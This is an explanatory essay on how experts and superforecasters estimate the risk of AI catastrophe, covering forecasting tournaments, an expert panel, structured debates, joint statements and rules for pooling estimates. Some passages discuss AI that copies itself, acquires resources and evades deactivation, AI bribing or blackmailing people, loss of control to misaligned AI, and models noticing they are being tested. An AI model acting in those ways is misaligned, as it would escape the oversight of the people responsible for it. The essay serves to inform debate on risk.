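Before the scoring, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argued for trusting the superforecasters. One reason was that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Another was a study in which superforecasters matched academics' best guesses about the effects of various interventions and gave more reliable ranges. The argument was reasonable at the time, and the paper described the evidence on track records as scant.

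The tournament's results have since weakened this argument, because superforecasters turned out to be no more accurate than the experts. Their skill at predicting other people's forecasts is also less impressive than it looks. Hadshar notes that they beat the experts only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

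A correlation near zero doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for judging long-run risk. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed. But neither side can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with it. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and experts and superforecasters differ on some of them. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while superforecasters gave 1%.

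A survey of 421 people, most of them worried about AI, had a similar result. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The respondents also predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that their median forecasts for AI tests were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted a score of 40% and the best AI got 40.7%. But they predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected machines able to do every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Worry about AI had evidently not made the respondents bad at forecasting the near future.

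### Faster than almost anyone expected

The most recent comparison covers a year and a half of very rapid AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd, who was more bullish than most people, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32% on the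 FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

One of the most accurate predictions was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by forecasters who are very worried about AI. According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. But forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now have also been right.

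Todd chose which predictions to compare, and several were Todd's own, so this comparison is less systematic than the tournament's scoring. In both, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. If superforecasters gave low estimates of the danger because they thought powerful AI was a long way off, those estimates should now be higher. But many of the tournament's arguments against extinction didn't depend on when powerful AI would arrive. Some participants argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, or that humans would defend themselves. Fast progress in mathematics is little evidence about either claim.

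### Uncertainty and disagreement in a standing panel

Since June 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers a new set of questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as people policymakers would be likely to consult. They include leading computer scientists and economists, technical staff at AI companies, and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

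The experts disagree a lot. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Another quarter gave it less than 30%. Their professions explain little of the disagreement, since economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers on average.

On many questions the panelists also say how unsure they are. Besides a middle estimate, each gives a low figure, with a 25% chance that the true value will fall below it, and a high figure, with a 25% chance that it will fall above. Murphy and colleagues used these answers to build one combined distribution for all the experts. It is wide for two reasons, because each expert is unsure and because the experts' central estimates differ. The standard way to separate the two uses variances:

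total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

Suppose one expert expects AI to score 40 on some test and another expects 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. Each forecast has a variance of 10², or 100. The central estimates each lie 10 points from their mean of 50, so the variance between them is also 100. The experts' uncertainty and their disagreement therefore each account for half of the total variance.

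Across all the questions that allowed experts to give a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within individual experts and 51% to disagreement between them. Even if all the experts adopted the same central estimate, about half of the variation would remain. This counts against the idea that the experts are each sure of a different future.

The 49% figure may not hold for extinction, a subject on which people could be much more entrenched. It comes from questions about things like electricity use and test scores, where people can give a range. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has given only a single number, which could be a firm conclusion or a guess.

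### Superforecasters move closer

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first wave, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver and described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and agriculture is at level 9.

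Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. On some questions superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. For example, the superforecasters' median year for AI to achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, and the experts' was 2030.

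Four months of argument in the tournament had barely changed anyone's views, but superforecasters shifted modestly after nine months of watching AI improve. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Agreement about AI's impact also doesn't imply agreement about its danger. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

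The next wave, in May and June 2026, was about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of a global catastrophe caused directly by AI under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

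| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, and in the slow scenario about 30%. Panelists with high and low estimates agreed that faster progress is riskier because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about how bad things would get before someone intervened. Some expected that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%.

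The panel also expects rapid progress to do a lot of good. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers June and July 2026, the median expert predicted that American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. An expert can therefore take a 10% risk of catastrophe seriously and still have reasons to want faster progress.

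### How much of the dispute is about speed

The panel's 2% and 10% are close to the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave for the same outcome in the 2022 tournament. A typical expert today can give an estimate close to either group's, depending on how fast they are told to assume AI will advance. Perhaps the two groups in the tournament disagreed mainly about the speed of AI progress.

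A questionnaire after the tournament provided a better test by asking both groups to assume the same timing. Hadshar reports the medians below, which come from the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who answered.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
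| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The groups disagreed about more than when AGI will arrive. Even when they assumed the same date, their estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of six. The gap in percentage points grew from about two to five, because both groups raised their estimates.

Superforecasters tripled their estimate when the period was extended by a century to 2200, while the experts hardly changed theirs. It seems that superforecasters think extinction could follow AGI but would probably take a long time, and that experts see most of the danger in the first few decades. On this reading, much of the dispute is about both how soon AGI will arrive and how quickly things would go wrong afterward. The evidence is thin because so few experts answered. The questions that assumed AGI also didn't specify the cause of extinction, so some of the increase for 2200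 could come from other dangers.

The panel's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much the speed of progress up to 2030 can explain. Let *r* be the probability that someone gives to rapid progress, and ignore the possibility of anything between rapid and slow. If they accept the median expert's figures for both scenarios, their overall probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is:

10% × *r* + 2% × (1 − *r*)

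This comes to 2.8% for someone who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and 6% for someone who thinks it has a 50% chance. One person's estimate can therefore be about twice another's even when they agree on how dangerous each scenario would be.

The 23% figure in the panel's first report can't be used as a value for *r*. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the panelists had been asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Their answers were forecasts of other panelists' opinions, and we can't work out from them how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. Predicting that a party will win 23% of the vote is not the same as giving it a 23% chance of winning the election. After readers pointed out the error in November 2025, the institute corrected its wording.

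The formula never gives more than 10%, whatever the value of *r*. People who put the risk at 80% or 95% must therefore think very capable AI is far more dangerous than the typical panelist thinks it is, however soon they expect it. Very low estimates are easier to explain by expectations of slow progress. The slow scenario describes the world only up to 2030, so someone who expects AI to stall for the rest of the century could reasonably give an estimate well below 2%.

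## Structured debates and joint reports

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly taken in each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who report the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

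Every participant estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual and covered only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
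|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the two groups' median risk estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. But the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group gave almost the same estimate.

### Understanding without agreement

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's views. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both positions, and their accounts of the other side mostly matched what the other side had written.

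When the sceptics described the concerned group's position, they left out its first point, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. A reader noticed the omission and commented on it under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The missing point is the reverse of the sceptics' own first point, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

Two people can agree on the probability of every step and still reach very different estimates of catastrophic risk, if one thinks catastrophe requires every step to go badly and the other thinks survival requires every step to go well. Suppose there are seven independent steps, each with an even chance of going well. The first person would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, and the second would put it at about 99.2%.

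Debate caused few of the changes in people's estimates. Six of the concerned group lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues see these results as "moderate" evidence that poor engagement did not cause the disagreement. That seems about right, but the sceptics had already been through four months of argument in the tournament and stayed below 1%, so a fresh group might have changed its estimates more.

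### Looking for a crux

Perhaps the two groups simply expected different things to happen in the next few years. To find out, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out what each person should believe if the event did not happen, since the two cases have to average out to the person's overall estimate:

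P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

A question is a good crux for one person if the answer is likely to change their estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues call this the *value of information*. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%, which means she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. For the concerned group, this would have been one of the better questions, but it gives Alice only about 2% of the information she would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

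A question's *value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people's views would be once they knew the answer. The best question on this measure was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild".

For example, a sceptic whom the study calls Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, while a participant it calls Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake gave METR's finding a 15% chance and would hardly change that risk estimate if the finding came. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and would raise the risk estimate to 30.5% if it came and lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. Their gap would therefore widen to about 30 points with the finding and narrow to about 19 without it. The organisers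 weighted these two gaps using a compromise probability of 22% for the finding (the geometric mean of the pair's odds), which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scoring scale, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

Even that small gain depends on whose forecast is right. If the alarming finding has the 31.5% probability that Yael gives it, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Anyone who expects future evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. The expected gap narrows only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does.

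The table gives group medians for six of the questions. The last column is the median across all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and a minus sign means the pair would expect to disagree more.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (sceptics) | Chance (concerned) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% | 5.35% |
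| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% | 2.11% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% | 0.57% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% | 0.09% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% | −1.95% |
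| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% | −10.33% |

The METR question, in its long or short version, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold if evaluators reported these abilities, but gave such a report only a 1% chance. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% has to give a low chance to evidence that would raise it to 1%. If that chance were above 10%, their present estimate would already have to be above 0.1%.

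Each group would be most influenced by its own kind of expert. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the outcome would not affect their estimate at all. It is sensible to defer to people whose judgement you trust, but it means that when experts on one side change their minds, the other side may not be persuaded.

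Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers in that question, is no less worried than before. In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

Some much-discussed events mattered very little to participants' risk estimates. The median participant in both groups would not have changed their estimate if the US government required tests of AI systems before release, or if AI wrote successful apps and academic review articles by itself. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems, and the concerned group gave 10%. The concerned group's median risk estimate would have been 20% if this happened and about 24% if it didn't. AI has since solved famous open problems, and by these participants'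 own account that should have done almost nothing to settle their dispute.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that different expectations about the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement. Their evidence supports this for any single question, but participants considered the questions one at a time, so nobody knows how much a series of surprising answers would reduce the disagreement.

### Danger within decades or centuries

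Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively. They disagreed about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never.

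Participants also considered a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The two groups' views on these outcomes were surprisingly close.

| Period in which AI causes a severe harm | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
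| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a 30% chance of severe harm for the median sceptic and 40% for the median concerned participant. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.) As in the questionnaire after the tournament, the sceptics seemed to expect the danger to come later.

The two groups agreed less than these totals suggest, because they were worried about different harms. The concerned group's median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried about people misusing AI in ways that make life miserable, at 4% against 2%. It is also hard to put much weight on a forecast for the year 3023. The timing matters in practice too, because a danger that arrives after 2200 leaves several generations to prepare for it.

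The sceptics expected a long delay. They thought AI would struggle with a "long tail" of important tasks, just as self-driving cars took years to deal with rare situations. They also thought that AI would need robots to gain power over the physical world, and that companies or governments might decide not to deploy it. The concerned group replied that AI would speed up its own development, and could act through computer networks or by bribing and blackmailing people.

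They also argued about motives. Blake pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to hunt down every last one. An AI might be just as indifferent to humanity, and for many possible goals, killing everyone would be a waste of effort. The concerned group thought an AI with harmless-sounding goals could still kill people as a side effect, or to stop them from interfering. They added that one AI with unlimited ambitions might be enough, however modest the others were. The cockroach comparison is fairly reassuring about an AI that hates us, but less so about one that wants the same land and energy as we do.

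Even very rapid economic growth would not have settled the disagreement. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. When participants imagined that this had happened, ten of the 22 thought a catastrophe would be more likely, eight thought it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as proof that people can control very powerful AI, and others took it only as proof that such AI exists.

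### Different starting points

The last hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

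Readers of the institute's summary disputed this last contrast. One said it counts as a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects; otherwise it might be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the debate itself, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while the other side can point to the historical record. The first reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one's failure to convince people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

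That reply is weaker now, because superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. It still has some force, since AI progress is only one step in the argument. This is the hardest of the four hypotheses to test, and the study's evidence for it comes largely from what 22 people wrote. The institute lists it as an open question whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast less accurately.

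### Rivals who expect the same next few years

Two years later, another group of opponents looked for near-term disagreements and found none. Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and then advances explosively, met with the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why it is so hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

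At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a list of 11 points they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all thought AI might soon match or beat experts on most existing tests and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should give today's AI control of critical systems, and that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

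Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both also accept that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, the world will not be normal at all. They disagree about whether it will arrive that soon. Kapoor and Narayanan think developers can't build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from slow contact with the real world. Kokotajlo's side expects automated research to overcome that obstacle. They also disagree about what to do if alignment fails. Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in other ways of controlling AI, which Kokotajlo's side expects to stop working once AI is far more capable than people.

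One of the predictions shared by the two opposing camps already looks wrong. Kapoor and colleagues all expected that AI would still be unable to make new scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem came less than a year after they made this prediction, so it has failed at least for mathematics. The agreement between the camps did not make the forecast more reliable.

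Kokotajlo debated again in November 2026, this time against Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress. The host, Patel, writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they agreed on much more than expected. Both thought society needs a serious plan for superintelligence and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may later need a treaty.

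They disagreed mainly about a *software-only singularity*, in which AIs doing AI research find ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips. Each improvement speeds up the next, until the AIs make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

We will know by 2029 who was closer, but the outcome won't settle whose view is right. Suppose a reader trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally, and takes Erdil's forecast to be 15% and Kokotajlo's to be 50%. If the forecast event doesn't happen, the reader's confidence in Erdil's view should rise from 50% to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.50), or 63%. If it does happen, the reader's confidence in Kokotajlo's view should rise from 50% to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15), or 77%.

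Both men have changed their forecast dates in response to events. The opening section of an earlier interview Erdil gave to Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", and his median for full automation is now 2040. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 during 2025, and he now expects superintelligence in 2027.

Their other crux, which has no such deadline, is how AIs will treat people once the AIs greatly outnumber and outthink them, and whether the mostly pleasant behavior of today's AIs is evidence about this. Observers can study how AI behaves as it becomes more capable, but an AI that people can still switch off is in a very different position from one they can't. This resembles the dispute about goals in the 2023 collaboration, which no question with a 2030 deadline came close to resolving.

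Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI will probably kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that humans will probably lose control to misaligned AI in a couple of years *unless* the companies slow down substantially, but that he doesn't think we will probably all be dead by then.

### What signers agree to

Joint statements can make the experts seem much more united than these debates do. The best known is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signers did not have to give a probability, a date or a policy. They included Yoshua Bengio, who that year put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%, and Dan Hendrycks, who put it above 80%.

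People with far lower estimates could also have signed. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. The list of signatures therefore shows that many experts take the danger seriously, but not how likely they think it is. It also can't show what share of experts agree, because nobody recorded how many saw the statement and decided not to sign.

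Signers of the October 2025 superintelligence statement went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, as well as strong public support. A person's p(doom) doesn't determine their position on this policy. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% might support a ban because the stakes are so high, and someone who thinks it is 50% might oppose one as unenforceable. Because the ban could be lifted only with broad scientific agreement, it would stay in place for as long as experts remained divided.

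### The International AI Safety Report

After a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments commissioned a regular review of the evidence, chaired by Bengio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who had criticized the AI Impacts survey as alarmist. Kapoor helped write the report.

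The International AI Safety Report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, any of the governments involved, or even its chair, Yoshua Bengio. The panel of government nominees gave only technical feedback, and the independent writers had the final say. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the report as proof that 100 experts or 30 governments agree about the risk.

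Where experts disagree, the report mostly sets out the possibilities and the reason for each. It describes three paths for AI progress up to 2030 as "plausible": a slowdown because data or energy runs short, continued progress at the present pace, or a dramatic acceleration because AI speeds up AI research. Erdil and Kokotajlo could both accept this description because it gives no probabilities. It is accurate, but it offers little help to a minister who wants to know which future to prepare for. Bengio seems to have recognized the problem. He writes in the foreword that this edition uses work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts.

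The writers also narrowed their subject to risks from the most advanced AI, leaving out topics such as bias and copyright that the first edition had covered. They left those topics partly to a new United Nations scientific panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI advances quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy, but they report how some companies responded to the same problem. In 2025, when tests could not rule out that several new models would help novices make biological weapons, the developers released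 the models with extra safeguards rather than waiting for proof of the danger.

Another way to act before experts agree is an "if-then" commitment, a developer's promise to take specific precautions if its AI shows a specific dangerous ability. People with very different estimates of the risk should find this fairly easy to accept. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration saw only a 1% chance that, by 2030, evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That sceptic should expect a rule that applies only after such a finding to impose almost no burden, while someone who expects the finding soon should see the rule as essential.

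The arrangement depends on tests that detect the ability when a model has it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now recognize more often when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This also weakens the best crux from 2023, because most of the convergence expected from it would come from evaluators finding nothing by 2030, and that result is less reassuring if the AI can tell it is being tested.

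## How to form a judgement from divergent estimates

The experts' estimates remain far apart after surveys, tournaments and debates. Anyone who wants a single probability has to combine them, which statisticians call *pooling*. The common pooling rules can give very different answers from the same estimates.

### Three ways to combine five estimates

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The simplest rule takes the mean:

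(0.01 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 90) / 5 = 23.2%

The median is the middle estimate, 5%. Another popular rule, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). The five experts' odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. The rule multiplies these together and takes the fifth root, because there are five of them:

(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.041

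Odds of 0.041 are the same as a probability of 0.041 / 1.041, or 4%. The results change a lot if one expert drops out:

| Experts included | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 23.2% | 5% | 4% |
| Without the one who said 90% | 6.5% | 3% | 1.1% |
| Without the one who said 0.01% | 29% | 12.5% | 16% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, which supplies 18 of its 23 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to estimates close to zero or one. For example, news sources give Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) as anything from 99.9% to 99.999999%. If Yampolskiy replaced the expert who said 90%, the mean would be 25% with either figure, but the geometric mean of odds would be 10% with the lower figure and 51% with the higher one. The result would therefore depend on which news source was used. If any expert answers zero, the geometric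 mean of odds is also zero, whatever the others think.

Each rule rests on a different assumption about the experts. The mean is correct if exactly one of them understands the situation and we have no idea which. Using the median means trusting the middle of the group most and ignoring how extreme the others are. Using the geometric mean of odds means treating each estimate as a measure of how strongly the evidence points one way or the other, and averaging those strengths.

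The geometric rule also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all five experts learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. By the rules of probability, each should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. The geometric rule then gives 29% whether the odds are multiplied before or after pooling. The mean gives 43% if they are multiplied before pooling and 75% if they are multiplied after.

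This doesn't make the geometric rule right for every purpose. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. But an arithmetic mean can describe the most likely situation poorly and still be the right number to act on. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 0.1%, and a 20% chance that it is 50%, should put the overall risk at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 50, or about 10%. The geometric rule with the same weights gives 0.4%, which barely reflects the 20% chance that the risk is 50%.

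### Shared evidence and missing experts

None of these rules accounts for how the experts reached their estimates. Two experts might both start out thinking that the risk is 1% and, after some research, arrive at 15% and 20%. If they read the same articles and judged them slightly differently, a sensible combined figure is somewhere in between, and the geometric rule gives 17%.

If the two experts found completely separate evidence, the combined figure should be much higher than either estimate. The first expert's evidence multiplied the odds by about 17 and the second's by about 25. Together they multiply the odds by more than 400, which raises the risk from 1% to 81%.

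The result also depends on the starting probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) treats the same two estimates, 15% and 20%, as independent evidence and combines them to get only 4%. That calculation in effect starts from even odds, so both estimates count as evidence against a catastrophe. The same pair of estimates can therefore be combined to give 4%, 17% or 81%, and a reader who sees only the estimates can't tell which result is justified.

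AI experts share much of their evidence, but not all of it, because some of them work with unreleased models. Nobody has measured how much they share, and surveys that collect only probabilities can't show it.

Self-selection is harder to deal with. Adding one more expert who says 90% to the original five raises the mean to 34%, the median to 12.5% and the geometric mean of odds to 9%. The results of real surveys also depend on who takes part, and no pooling rule can make up for people who were never asked or didn't answer.

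### When an equal disagrees

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which one person finds out that an equally capable person disagrees. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often in the past. One works out that they owe $43 each, and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer and regard the two answers as about equally likely.

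Adam Elga defends a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), arguing that we should give a peer's opinion the same weight as our own. If people were entitled to favour their own answers whenever they disagreed with a peer, they could look back over a long series of disagreements, decide that they had probably been right in most of them, and conclude that they were the better judge. It would be absurd to reach that conclusion without checking any of the answers.

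Thomas Kelly disagrees in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), arguing that what people should believe depends on the reasons and on who has weighed them correctly. If one friend added up the bill properly and the other made a mistake, their positions aren't symmetrical, even if they seem so to both of them. Splitting the difference gives a mistake as much influence as a sound calculation. Kelly also points out that the amount of disagreement is partly an accident. A tyrant could create unanimity by killing everyone who dissents, but the surviving opinion would be no better supported than before.

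Kelly's view seems right about what makes a belief reasonable, but it is hard to apply, because LeCun and Yudkowsky presumably both think they have weighed the reasons correctly. Elga's advice is easier to follow, but it applies only between peers, and he accepts that people in large disputes often don't regard each other as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has grounds to think the other's judgement on the whole subject is poor.

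The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments, so each could regard the other as careful and intelligent and still think that its method was wrong. Friends who disagree about how to split a restaurant bill can settle the matter with a calculator, but the two sides had no comparable check.

### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton has given one figure based on his own view of the evidence and another that allows for disagreement. In 2024 he said he thought the risk was "more than 50 percent", as quoted at If Anyone Builds It. He added that he doesn't usually say this, because other people think the risk is lower. After accounting for the opinions of everybody he knows, he arrives at 10 to 20%.

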